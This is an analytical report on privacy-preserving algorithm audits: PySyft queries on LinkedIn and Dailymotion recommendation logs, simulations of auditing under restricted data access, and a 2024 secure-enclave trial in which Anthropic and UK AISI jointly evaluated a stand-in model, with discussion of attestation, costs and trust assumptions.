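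The researchers also asked whether the choice of recommendation algorithm changed which job advertisements people saw. Wagh and colleagues say that the queries extracted the industry, educational attainment and exposure to job advertisements recorded in the log, but they give no result. A result would have been useful because Imana, Korolova and Heidemann had found an algorithm discriminating in job advertising, and a platform's own records could have replaced much of their laborious investigation. The education data would have helped, since a fair comparison has to allow for differences in qualifications. But the listed variables do not include sex or race, so they would not have been enough to repeat the earlier test.

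### Dailymotion's data and its manual approval

Dailymotion supplied 10 million records of video recommendations. The records linked details such as a video's ID, title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it, according to Beers and Toner. They also included a "suggestiveness score" from Dailymotion's systems. Despite its name, the score combined signs of violence with signs of sexual content, according to Wagh and colleagues.

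The researchers therefore relied on the platform's judgement of which videos were suggestive. In its transparency report for 2024, Dailymotion (2025) mentions a moderation tool that scores videos for potential harm by analysing their text and transcripts. If the suggestiveness score came from a similar tool, it could have missed a video with harmless words and explicit pictures. Dailymotion also confirms in the report that it joined the initiative in 2023 and opened data to independent researchers so they could look for algorithmic bias, but it does not mention what they found.

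The two platforms seem to have protected their data in different ways, though the sources conflict. The UK government case study says that the queries had differential privacy guarantees, under a budget that the data owner set and PySyft enforced. It makes no exception for Dailymotion. But Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion, unlike LinkedIn, chose manual approval, with its data governance team reviewing every query. They also describe the measure of inequality calculated for Dailymotion as "differentially private", which makes their account less clear.

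The account with manual approval is more credible. It explicitly contrasts the two companies and gives a reason for accepting Dailymotion's choice, whereas the case study describes the project in general terms. OpenDP had an incentive to advertise its library's use on both platforms, but it mentions the requirement only for LinkedIn. The researchers may still have added noise to some Dailymotion results without the company insisting on it, which would explain the stray phrase in the 2025 paper.

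Manual approval limits what Dailymotion could promise its users, because a reviewer cannot measure how much many approved answers reveal together. It was defensible for this dataset if the records mostly described videos, but it would be harder to defend for a log of what named or traceable people had watched.

### Suggestive videos on Dailymotion

Dailymotion used three recommendation algorithms, which Wagh and colleagues call A, B and C. Algorithm A, the main one, carried 77 per cent of the traffic and recommended videos across the whole range of suggestiveness scores. B and C handled only videos that scored below 0.5.

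Wagh and colleagues suggest that Dailymotion deliberately kept suggestive material away from B and C, to protect advertisers' brands or comply with regulations. The sharp cut-off supports this explanation, because the numbers would probably have tailed off gradually if B and C had merely served parts of the site where suggestive videos were rare. Dailymotion's recommender systems also leave out videos to which it has restricted access as sensitive, according to its published description of them. If this rule already applied in 2023, the high-scoring videos in A's log were ones that Dailymotion had scored as suggestive but had not restricted.

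Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion's algorithms do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. This is compatible with Algorithm A recommending such videos to most of the audience, because it could still have shown them less often than their share of the library would predict. Whether amplification is disproportionate depends on the comparison, and neither Beers and Toner nor Wagh and colleagues say what share of the available videos was highly suggestive.

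The answer also depends on whether the three algorithms are considered together or A is considered alone. Suppose that highly suggestive videos (those above 0.5) make up 10 per cent of the library and 12 per cent of A's recommendations. A then amplifies them by a fifth. If B and C carry the other 23 per cent of traffic and recommend none, the share across the whole site is 0.77 × 12, or about 9.2 per cent. That is below their share of the library, so Dailymotion as a whole does not amplify them. A's share would have to pass 13 per cent before the site-wide figure rose above 10.

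These numbers are invented, and A may well have recommended suggestive videos at or below their share of the library. In the 2025 paper, the researchers also plotted suggestiveness scores against view counts for each algorithm. If high-scoring videos had collected no more views than others, that would support the published conclusion. Still, a regulator concerned about what a typical visitor sees would want the result for A separately, because A made most of the recommendations.

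### How evenly the platforms spread their recommendations

The researchers also measured how far each platform concentrated its recommendations on a few items. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists developed for inequality of income. It is 0 when every item receives the same number of recommendations and approaches 1 when a single item out of many receives them all. For n items, where item i receives x_i recommendations and the average is m, the formula is

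G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n²m).

G is the average difference in recommendations between two items picked at random, divided by twice the average number of recommendations per item. If three videos receive one recommendation each and a fourth receives seven, the average is 2.5. Of the 16 ordered pairs of videos (including each video paired with itself), six have a difference of 6 and the rest have a difference of 0. The differences add up to 36, so G is 36 / (2 × 16 × 2.5) = 0.45.

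Wagh and colleagues report four coefficients and the share of recommendations that went to the top 10 per cent of items. The last column of the table shows the result of checking the coefficients against that share.

| Ranking system | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% | Lowest Gini possible with that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% | 0.15 |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% | 0.13 |
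| Dailymotion, algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% | 0.65 |
| Dailymotion, algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% | 0.38 |

The check splits the videos into two groups and ignores differences within each group. For algorithm A, the average number of recommendations per video is set at 1. The top tenth of videos receive 75 per cent of the total, so they average 7.5 each. The other nine tenths share 25 per cent and average about 0.28. Two videos picked at random come from different groups with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the gap between them is then about 7.22. The average gap is 0.18 × 7.22 = 1.3. Half of that, 0.65, is the lowest value the coefficient can take, because differences within a group can only raise it. The calculation simplifies to the top group's share of recommendations minus its share of the videos, or 0.75 − 0.10.

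None of the four coefficients is below its minimum, so the table is at least internally consistent. But Dailymotion's 0.68 is surprisingly close to its minimum. Differences within the top tenth and within the remaining nine tenths together account for only 0.03. The remaining nine tenths add 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 times their own Gini coefficient to the total, so that coefficient can be no higher than about 0.13. That means 90 per cent of the videos received almost equal numbers of recommendations, more equal than the distribution at LinkedIn. Even if the true figure for A were 0.71, the top of the stated range, the coefficient for these videos could not exceed 0.27.

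This pattern is unusual, because audiences for online video tend to vary widely even among unpopular videos. A likely explanation is that the 10 million records covered a short period or a small sample, in which most videos appeared only once or twice. Rounding and added noise could also explain some of it. If the sample was that limited, the coefficient would depend partly on its size, and a longer log might give a different value.

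OpenMined says that LinkedIn distributes content more evenly "across users" than Dailymotion, where the top tenth of videos receive three quarters of recommendations. This appears to compare people on LinkedIn with videos on Dailymotion. If the LinkedIn figure describes users, it may mostly reflect how often people open the site, since each session produced one row of data. If it describes posts, the two platforms would still differ for reasons unrelated to fairness. Much of a LinkedIn feed comes from a person's own contacts, which spreads attention over many authors, while a video site can show the same popular clip to everyone.

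Wagh and colleagues nevertheless call LinkedIn's distribution "more equitable". An even spread is not always better for users, who may all want to watch the same news report on election day.

Comparisons within one platform avoid some of these problems. At LinkedIn the AI ranker produced slightly more concentration than the traditional one, 0.31 against 0.28. Wagh and colleagues do not explain what the traditional ranker was or what the margins of 0.02 on these figures represent. If they are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is about 0.028, and the difference of 0.03 is not statistically significant. If they are 95 per cent margins, the difference is barely significant.

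The gap between Dailymotion's algorithms A (0.68) and B (0.44) is far too large for such margins to explain. It is the clearest sign in the published figures that two ranking systems on one platform treated content differently. The cause could be the design of the algorithms or the videos available to each, since B had no access to videos scoring 0.5 or higher. The researchers could have separated these explanations by recalculating A's coefficient using only videos below 0.5, which required no data beyond what Dailymotion had already loaded.

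## What the platform audits could and could not show

Researchers who cannot see the real data have to develop their code on the owner's mock data, which caused the main practical difficulty at LinkedIn. According to Wagh and colleagues, the mock data were smaller than the production data and roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped), with few outliers, while the production data had long tails and many outliers. The researchers had unforeseen problems when they moved their code to the production data, and had to learn what those data looked like from the results of successive requests.

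### Why tidy mock data mislead

Mock data have the same columns as the real data, but not necessarily the same spread of values. A program can therefore read every column correctly and still depend on an assumption that is false for the real data.

Differential privacy forces researchers to make some of these assumptions. To calculate an average, the researcher must choose an upper limit for each person's value in advance, because that limit determines how much noise the server adds. The server lowers any larger value to the limit. Suppose a researcher wants the average number of posts that members saw in a month. In the mock data the values cluster around 50 and none exceeds 100, so the researcher sets the limit at 100. In the real data, 95 per cent of members saw 10 posts and 5 per cent saw 1,000. The true average is 59.5, but the program returns about 14.5 and displays no error message.

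A limit of 1,000 would fix this but add ten times as much noise. At ε = 0.1, the noise on the total would have a scale of 1,000/0.1 = 10,000. That is only 0.1 posts per member in a group of 100,000, but 50 posts per member in a group of 200, which is nearly as much as the average.

Each retry at LinkedIn added to the members' total privacy loss. If a researcher has a total privacy budget of 1 and uses 0.6 of it to find out how the values are spread, the final answer has 2.5 times as much noise as it would with the whole budget. At Dailymotion, staff reviewed every query, so a corrected program meant another review. Wagh and colleagues do not say how many retries the researchers needed or how long the reviews took, but they say that running the LinkedIn queries would have been impossible without mock data.

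Owners could make mock data more realistic, but a faithful copy of the tail would reveal something about the most active real users. A safer option is to release a few noisy percentiles at the start and build the mock data to match them. The first researcher's descriptive statistics served a similar purpose for the later projects. Even so, analysts have to give up the basic habit of looking through the records for oddities before calculating anything. *Don't Look at the Data!* (Sarathy, Song and colleagues, 2023) examines how differential privacy changes data scientists' working practices and raises ethical questions about training them to accept its constraints.

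### How limited access affects accuracy

Correct code can still produce misleading results if its data are noisy or incomplete. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, all at the University of Oxford, measured this effect in *Access Denied* (2025) by simulating audits of two models. Their study is one of the few relevant ones from outside the group that ran the pilots.

Zaccour and colleagues trained two models. One predicted which of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, and the other predicted which of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They trained each model on 70 per cent of the records and used the rest to measure how differently it treated racial groups, repeating this over 100 random splits. Their benchmark was the 95 per cent confidence interval from the full audit data. They then degraded the data in various ways, counted how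 many of the new estimates fell inside that interval, and checked whether an auditor would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

In the most restricted arrangement, the auditor received only a noisy confusion matrix for each group. This table counts the model's correct and incorrect predictions of each kind. Such counts can support a serious finding. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such counts to compare how a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowances treated different gender groups. The comparison later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

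The table shows the share of estimates inside the benchmark interval when Zaccour and colleagues had built a large racial disparity into the results.

| Model | People in the audit data | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 7,750 (all) | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Parole | 5,000 | 45% | 97% | 99% |
| Parole | 1,000 | 12% | 41% | 52% |
| Insurance | 66,525 (all) | 73% | 100% | 100% |
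| Insurance | 5,000 | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Insurance | 1,000 | 4% | 8% | 20% |

The published figures for small disparities are less reliable, because they are identical at 5,000 and 1,000 people, probably through a copying error.

Privacy noise was often a smaller problem than sample size. For the insurance model with 5,000 people, doubling ε from 0.5 to 1 raised the share of estimates inside the benchmark interval only from 44 to 46 per cent. Most of the shortfall came from the small sample, whose estimates vary more than the narrow interval allows. An estimate outside the interval can still lead an auditor to the right conclusion. Zaccour and colleagues judged that even with 1,000 people, an auditor was very unlikely to misread the result once ε reached 0.5.

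These results do not transfer directly to LinkedIn, because each person appears only once in a confusion matrix, while a LinkedIn user could have a row for every session. If one user may contribute 50 rows and the owner protects whole users, the owner would need an ε of 25 to keep the noise as low as in the Oxford simulation at ε = 0.5. Zaccour and colleagues recommend that owners tell auditors the sample size and the privacy budget so that auditors can judge how reliable the answers are. Readers of an audit need the same information, but the main accounts of the LinkedIn study omit its ε.

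Auditors in a second arrangement had individual records and the model's predictions, or could query the model themselves. With only 30 per cent of the records, the share of estimates inside the benchmark interval fell to 68 per cent on average. The parole model was biased against Black defendants, but more than a tenth of the samples of 1,000 people, and a quarter of the samples of 500, suggested a slight bias against white defendants.

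Gaps in the records also made the results less reliable. If the auditor ran the parole model on data with columns missing, the results became unreliable after five to seven of the less important columns were lost. For the insurance model, losing two or three was enough. Losing 1 per cent of the disadvantaged group's values in the five most important columns reduced the share inside the interval to 72 per cent.

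When auditors had individual records but no access to the model or its predictions, they had to train a replica. The replica worked as well as the actual predictions if the sample left for the audit was the same size. But training it used most of the records, so the parole audit needed about 160 per cent more data to become reliable.

Synthetic data performed worst, with almost none of the estimates falling inside the interval. Every generator the team tried understated the disparities, and one, PrivBayes, made the model look fair whether or not it was. Owners can still use synthetic records as mock data for debugging, but auditors should not base findings on them. Twitter's planned replication on synthetic data could have tested OpenMined's software but would have been weak evidence about Twitter's algorithm.

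PySyft falls between the first two arrangements. The researcher receives only totals, but the code runs on individual records, so the researcher can choose which totals to request, such as the number of missing values in each group. A companion article, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), calls this kind of remote analysis a compromise between privacy and flexibility. It cites the LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits as showing that such analysis is valuable, provided that the owner cooperates and auditors have enough freedom in their queries.

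### Rare content

Reoffending was common in the parole data, at 58 per cent, while extremist material is probably a tiny share of what any large platform recommends. The noise added to protect privacy does not shrink as counts get smaller, so it can hide real differences between small counts.

If two algorithms with equal traffic recommended extremist videos 20 and 40 times, chance variation alone would give the difference a standard deviation of √(20 + 40), or about 7.7. The gap of 20 would be 2.6 standard deviations, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, with each person counted once, adds a standard deviation of 14 to each count and raises the standard deviation of the difference to about 21. The gap is then less than one standard deviation, and the noise has a 14 per cent chance of reversing the order of the two counts.

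A log 100 times as long would solve this problem if it covered many more people, because noise of 14 hardly matters on counts of 2,000 and 4,000. It would help much less if the same few people did most of the viewing, because hiding any one person's contribution would also hide much of the pattern. Zaccour and colleagues describe a similar conflict for small demographic subgroups. Auditors need at least several hundred records for each group, but people in small, marginalised groups may need the strongest privacy protection. Manual approval, as at Dailymotion, avoids the noise, but a reviewer must then decide whether a count of 20 is safe to release.

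Mistakes in labelling also matter more when the content is rare. If one in 100,000 of Dailymotion's 10 million records involved an extremist video, there would be 100 such records. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless records would add about 10,000 false positives. A researcher with the raw data would discover this by watching a sample of the flagged videos, but a PySyft user would first need the data owner to approve the release of those videos' IDs.

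### What the platforms loaded and approved

LinkedIn loaded only the top-ranked post of each session into the log, which limited the audit more than the software did. If a change to the algorithm moved a harmful post from first place to second, the post would disappear from the log, though anyone who scrolled down would still see it. PySyft could have run queries on a fuller log if LinkedIn had supplied one.

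Neither audit measured paths to extremist content, which are sequences of what a person watched, what the platform recommended next and how the person responded.

Even a complete log of such sequences would be hard to interpret, because people who look for extremist videos will probably get more recommendations for them. A company can separate the algorithm's influence from the viewer's taste by giving randomly chosen users a different version of the algorithm. This may be why *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* favoured methods that only the companies could apply. The researchers in the pilots could only query records of past activity.

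The companies also decided which questions to approve. Neither Wagh and colleagues nor Beers and Toner mention a refusal, which could mean that the companies were open-minded or that the researchers asked only questions they expected to be approved. Researchers who depend on an owner's goodwill have a reason to avoid hostile questions. A public register of submitted and refused requests would help outsiders tell which explanation is right.

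### Whether the logs were complete

Researchers using basic PySyft have to trust what the owner says about the data, so they cannot tell whether a log is complete. Beers and Toner describe possible future versions with checks against owners who delete prediction logs or swap an audited model for an unaudited one.

Deleting a small part of a recommendation log could change an audit's finding. Suppose that highly suggestive videos make up 10 per cent of a library but 12 per cent of 10 million recommendations. Removing about 222,000 of those 1.2 million rows, or 2.2 per cent of the whole log, would bring their share down to 10 per cent and erase the sign of amplification. If the owner picked those rows at random, the rest would look normal, and PySyft would return correct answers about the altered log. Zaccour and colleagues cite earlier research on "faking fairness" by manipulating data before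 an audit. There is no evidence that LinkedIn or Dailymotion did this, but an honest mistake in exporting a log could have the same effect.

A researcher could partly check the data on the server by running test accounts, recording what the platform showed them first, and querying the server for the number of matching rows. Because differential privacy hides any single account, the check might need about a hundred test accounts. It would also miss deletions that didn't affect the test accounts' rows, and platforms often forbid such accounts.

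SpaceXAI invited Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, to help release the "For You" recommendation engine used on X. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) warns that releasing the running weights alone could create fraud risks without establishing which system the company had released. Tang sees the same problem in safety tests of AI models, where outsiders cannot confirm that the tested system is the one in use or that the transcript is complete.

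### The claim that legitimate barriers are gone

*OpenMined*, the case study on the UK government's website, draws the sweeping conclusion from the pilot that "privacy, security, and IP are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI systems. Beers and Toner say, a little more cautiously, that owners can no longer use these concerns as "conclusive excuses".

There is evidence for this view. Four researchers got results from production records that contained personal and business information, and the two companies were satisfied enough with the protections to take part. The Oxford simulations support the privacy part of the view, at least for common outcomes and large samples.

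Burnat and Davidson (2025), in *The Accountability Paradox*, also conclude that the barriers are institutional rather than technical. They reviewed the access policies of X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta and rated commercial partners' access at the end of 2024 as "extensive" at all four, while researchers faced fees or tight restrictions. This makes it harder to believe that privacy is the platforms' only reason for refusing researchers, although commercial partners may not receive the logs an auditor needs. Burnat and Davidson propose privacy software but did not test it, so their evidence is stronger on the companies' motives than on the technology.

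The case study's conclusion is still too broad. The accounts report no leak, but they do not describe anyone trying to cause one. The owner also has to run outsiders' code on its own servers, which is a security risk. The claim about intellectual property is the weakest, because the approved answer may itself be a trade secret, such as how strongly a ranking system favours paid posts. The pilot supports only the narrower conclusion that a company cannot credibly reject every question about its logs on these grounds.

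The claim that the method avoided extensive legal review is plausible, since lawyers probably worry less when no records leave the company. But Beers and Toner do not say how long the legal work took, what terms the researchers accepted or how a conventional agreement would have compared. Neither does OpenMined, which makes the related claim about legal liability.

Some of the scrutiny probably moved from lawyers to other staff, since Dailymotion's governance team read every query and LinkedIn's data managers set the budgets. The conditions were also favourable, with anonymised data, uncontroversial questions and government backing. A request to study terrorist recruitment would probably require legal review again. Zaccour and colleagues point out that data protection law does not generally forbid research access. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires data to be adequate for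 its purpose as well as limited to what is necessary. Some of the legal review that the software avoided may therefore have reflected corporate caution more than legal necessity.

Even if both claims were entirely right, a company with no obligation to answer could still refuse an audit without justifying its decision, though better software would make the refusal harder to defend.

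## The trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024

In the platform audits, only the company had secrets to protect, so it could run the analysis on its own server. This doesn't work when the evaluator has a secret too. To test a language model, a computer has to hold the model's weights and the test questions in readable form at the same time, and whoever controls the computer can copy both. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting them, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) dismisses it as still too slow for AI models.

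Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. P_M is the set of information that the model owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is the set that the evaluator needs from the owner. The two sides have a privacy problem if these sets overlap. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem is mutual if these sets overlap as well. Access to a model counts as information here, so the weights are in the first overlap. The evaluator's questions are in the second whenever the test runs on the owner's machines.

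Bucknall and colleagues argue that earlier work on access focused on the company's secrets and neglected the evaluator's. They cite OpenAI's o3 model, which outsiders could reach only through OpenAI's own service. Evaluators therefore tested it only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, not on the fully private questions.

OpenMined argued in its 2023 tutorial that it is hard to find a trusted third party to hold both secrets. Its example is a study that combines data from a hospital and a bank. An organisation that understands both fields well enough to protect the data probably works in one of them, and so has a conflict of interest. The same problem arises with AI models, because the organisations best able to guard a leading company's weights include its competitors. OpenMined instead proposed using a secure enclave as the intermediary, with software that lets each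 party veto any use of its own data.

### The partnership with the Frontier AI Taskforce

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a British government team that evaluated the risks of advanced AI, announced a partnership with OpenMined in its second progress report on 30 October 2023, a year before the trial's results came out. The partners aimed to develop and deploy infrastructure for safety research across governments and AI research organisations. The announcement did not mention enclaves or name a company that would take part. Several large AI companies had promised the Taskforce early access to their models that June, and it was still working out the arrangements with them.

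The same report announced that Rumman Chowdhury, the former head of Twitter's META team, had joined the Taskforce to work on safety infrastructure, among other things. Her earlier link with OpenMined may have helped bring OpenMined and the Taskforce together, although the report does not make this connection. The Taskforce's work then passed to the new AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

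*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, published by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in November 2024, is the main account of the trial. Of its 33 authors, 28 were at OpenMined, four at Anthropic and one at UK AISI. The UK AISI author, Ishan Mishra, also co-wrote OpenMined's 2023 tutorial. The account therefore mostly reflects the view of the software's developers, with little from the government evaluators who would use it.

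### How an enclave works

A cloud company could read the data on a computer it rents out, or it could run a different program from the one the customer requested and return false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave guards against both.

The manufacturer burns a unique secret into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from this secret to sign messages, and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. A valid signature then shows that a message came from a genuine chip, provided that the secret has not leaked and the manufacturer has kept its own certification keys secure.

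When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops. The cloud company's staff can still copy the memory, but they can't read the copy without the key.

The enclave uses a hash function to show an outsider which program is running, since encryption alone does not reveal this. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The enclave hashes each layer of its software as it loads, from the firmware through the operating system to the application, with each layer hashing the next before handing over control.

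In one common scheme, the machine keeps a running value r and updates it at every layer:

r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(layer)).

H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two strings end to end. The final value depends on every layer and the order in which the layers loaded. If an attacker alters the operating system, the value changes at that step, and loading the correct application afterwards does not restore it.

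The chip puts these measurements into an attestation report and signs it. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated at start-up. Only this enclave can decrypt data encrypted with that key, so a machine in the middle cannot pass on a genuine report and then read the data.

Each party makes three checks before it sends anything. It traces the signature back to the manufacturer. It confirms that the report includes a random number it has just supplied, since otherwise someone could replay an old report. It then compares the measurements with the values it expects, and withholds its data if any differ.

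A matching hash identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. The report would still be valid if the program let an administrator log in remotely or copied data out of the enclave. The parties therefore have to examine the source code and confirm that the running program came from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if one party builds the software alone, the others cannot rule out a hidden function that reveals their data. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which every party compiles the same source code and gets an identical file. Trask and colleagues do not say whether Anthropic or UK AISI rebuilt the software for the trial.

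### The graphics processor

Large language models run on GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support this kind of protected computing, but it depends on an enclave in the machine's main processor to prepare the data and set up the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the design by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip. The GPU has its own burned-in key and produces its own signed report. The two processors encrypt the data they exchange because an attacker who controls the machine could tap the connection.

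The GPU has to decrypt the data before it can calculate with them. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its memory, which sits inside the same package as the processor. NVIDIA's protection relies on nobody opening the package and probing it, an attack that Gu and colleagues describe as difficult and likely to destroy the chip. They also found it hard to assess the system as a whole because NVIDIA keeps most of the relevant components closed.

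### The trust assumption

*Double Blind Evals* says that the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection. In the 2024 trial, the operator was Microsoft and the chip makers were AMD and NVIDIA. All three have a strong commercial reason not to steal a customer's secrets, but a government with secret test questions might still worry that the United States government has legal power over all three.

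The assumption also holds only if the hardware has no serious flaws. SecurityWeek reported that in 2025 researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology used physical access to a machine to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, and that the keys could then be used to defeat NVIDIA's protection too. Cloud operators have physical access to their machines, so an operator willing to attack a customer might not need the chip maker's help.

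The participants checked the signed reports with attestation services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA, which gave Microsoft a second role in the trial. Trask and colleagues say, correctly in principle, that the parties do not need to trust the cloud provider and that anyone could run the checking service. But a party that accepts Microsoft's verdict on a machine in Microsoft's own data centre is trusting Microsoft more than the collusion argument implies. The party could avoid this by checking the chip makers' signatures itself.

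### The set-up

Anthropic and UK AISI each installed a Datasite, the PySyft server that holds an owner's private assets, on a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines managed as one by software that starts and monitors programs). Each cluster needed at least two machines, with eight processors and 16 GB of memory. The third component was a confidential container, a packaged program running inside an enclave, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It used AMD's enclave technology, SEV-SNP, together with an NVIDIA H100, and ran its own copy of PySyft.

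The participants used public assets in place of secret ones. GPT-2, a model from 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's Claude models. Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, stood in for UK AISI's confidential questions. Each Datasite held one of these stand-ins and a mock version of it.

### One job from start to finish

A researcher at either organisation could propose a test. In this case, UK AISI provided the evaluation code, according to Beers and Toner. The researcher used the mock assets to write a Python program that sent questions to the model, and the program could import any outside software package.

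The researcher submitted the program with policies for its inputs, its outputs and the conditions under which it could run. Both organisations had to approve the request, whereas in the platform audits only the company did. Their staff reviewed the program and policies separately, and could check the enclave's attestation report themselves. Each side then signed the code without having seen the other's private asset. Both could follow the project's history in a shared log.

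Once both sides had approved, the researcher started the job. PySyft tied the enclave to this project, and the two Datasites sent it the model and the questions over encrypted channels. The enclave ran the program and released the result only to the researcher. It then shut down and removed any remaining data.

The table shows what each side would have been able to see if the assets had been secret.

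| Item | Model owner | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Model architecture | Yes | Yes |
| Test questions | No | Yes |
| Evaluation code | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Only if the agreed policy allows it | Yes |

Human review matters a great deal in this design because the enclave runs whatever code the two sides have approved, including any mistakes in it. For example, if Anthropic's reviewer missed evaluation code that wrote the model's weights into the result file along with the scores, the enclave would deliver the weights to UK AISI. The attestation report would still correctly confirm that the enclave had run the approved code. Outside packages add to the risk because a careful reviewer would also have to read them or have good reason to trust them.

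### Twenty-eight minutes

Creating, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone involved on the same call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the program and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, about 4 per cent. The participants spent the other 27 minutes or so reaching agreement, and Trask and colleagues conclude that future research should look for ways to shorten this part. They regard the computing time as an engineering matter and cite a slowdown of less than 5 per cent for the GPU enclave.

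Beers and Toner write that running the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and the dataset were in the enclave. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, but it would be odd to use both to describe the same run. Beers and Toner may have heard about a different run or included work that the participants left out. The participants' figure is better to use because it is exact and comes with an explanation of what it covers.

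Neither figure includes the time spent setting up the servers or getting permission to take part. Trask and colleagues had named the time needed to gather approvals as one of three measures for judging the trial, along with the parties' trust in the system and its ease of use, but they don't say how long approvals took. The omission matters because a company's lawyers and security staff could easily take weeks to review a request that involved real weights.

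The 4 per cent share is also a poor guide to a realistic test. The same code can put five questions or 5,000 to a model, so a larger test lengthens the computation but not necessarily the review. If the computation took ten hours and the review still took 27 minutes, the review, rather than the computation, would account for about 4 per cent of the time.

Moving a large model would take time too. The largest models in 2025 had up to a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. At two bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 2,000 GB. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, the transfer alone would take about 27 minutes, as long as the participants' whole discussion. A faster connection would shorten this, and the owner could send the encrypted weights in advance.

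Memory is a harder limit. The trial used one H100, which typically has 80 GB, and the weights of that model would fill 25 of them. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, the connections between H100s are not encrypted, so protected data have to take a slower route through the main processor. Newer hardware has removed this obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the connections between GPUs and includes them in attestation.

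### A comparison from Cambridge

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge provide some evidence from outside OpenMined on costs in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They built a prototype for running safety tests in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave had no GPU, so they used a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests and compared the enclave with three ordinary set-ups. The table gives speed and price per token (a word or piece of a word), and its last column gives the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

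| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight cores at the same hourly price | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU without an enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave was about 10 per cent slower than an ordinary machine with the same number of cores, and cost about twice as much because it needed a larger machine. The lack of a GPU had a far bigger effect. The enclave was 110 times slower than the GPU and 48 times as expensive per token, which supports the decision to use an H100 in the 2024 trial.

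Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished system on protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times the ordinary cost. That is much more than the 5 per cent cited by Trask and colleagues, but the lower estimate is for calculations on the GPU, while the higher one seems to be for the whole service. The trial did not settle the question because its participants published no comparison with an unprotected run.

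In the Cambridge design, the enclave also publishes a signed record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When members of the public later use the model in another enclave, they can check that its hash matches the one in the record. This would address Tang's complaint that outsiders cannot tell whether the tested system is the one in use. In the 2024 trial, the result went to one researcher, and the published account describes no such check. Bucknall and colleagues point out that companies may have a reason to switch versions, because the version that performs best in a safety test may not be the most useful commercially.

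### What got in the way

The three computers had to communicate directly, which the organisations' firewalls blocked by default. Each connection required a rule change to admit traffic from the specific other party, and both sides had to approve it. This is manageable with three participants, which have three possible connections between them, but five would have ten. In August 2026 OpenMined listed practical problems that its pilots had revealed and academic work had largely overlooked, and the first was how to avoid opening new holes in firewalls.

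The reviewers saw a lot of technical detail during the approval process. They told OpenMined that they would prefer simple summaries of what the system guaranteed, like the lock icon in a web browser, which indicates a secure connection without showing the certificates behind it.

A browser can display the lock because its makers have already decided which certificate authorities to trust. Someone would similarly have to decide which software measurements are acceptable for an enclave, and the two sides may not want to leave that decision to OpenMined or a cloud company. The lock also does not show whether a website is honest. Similarly, an enclave icon could confirm that the approved code had run, but reviewers would still need to judge whether they should have approved it.

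*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software, reports similar difficulties. Interviews and workshops with AI companies, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics between 2021 and 2023 suggested that people struggled more with interpreting the guarantees and coordinating decisions than with the computing. The designer's prototypes included a page where the parties could discuss and vote on a proposed computation, and a simplified view of its progress for people without technical training. According to the case study, these ideas later informed the trial, so its support for the participants' conclusion is not independent.

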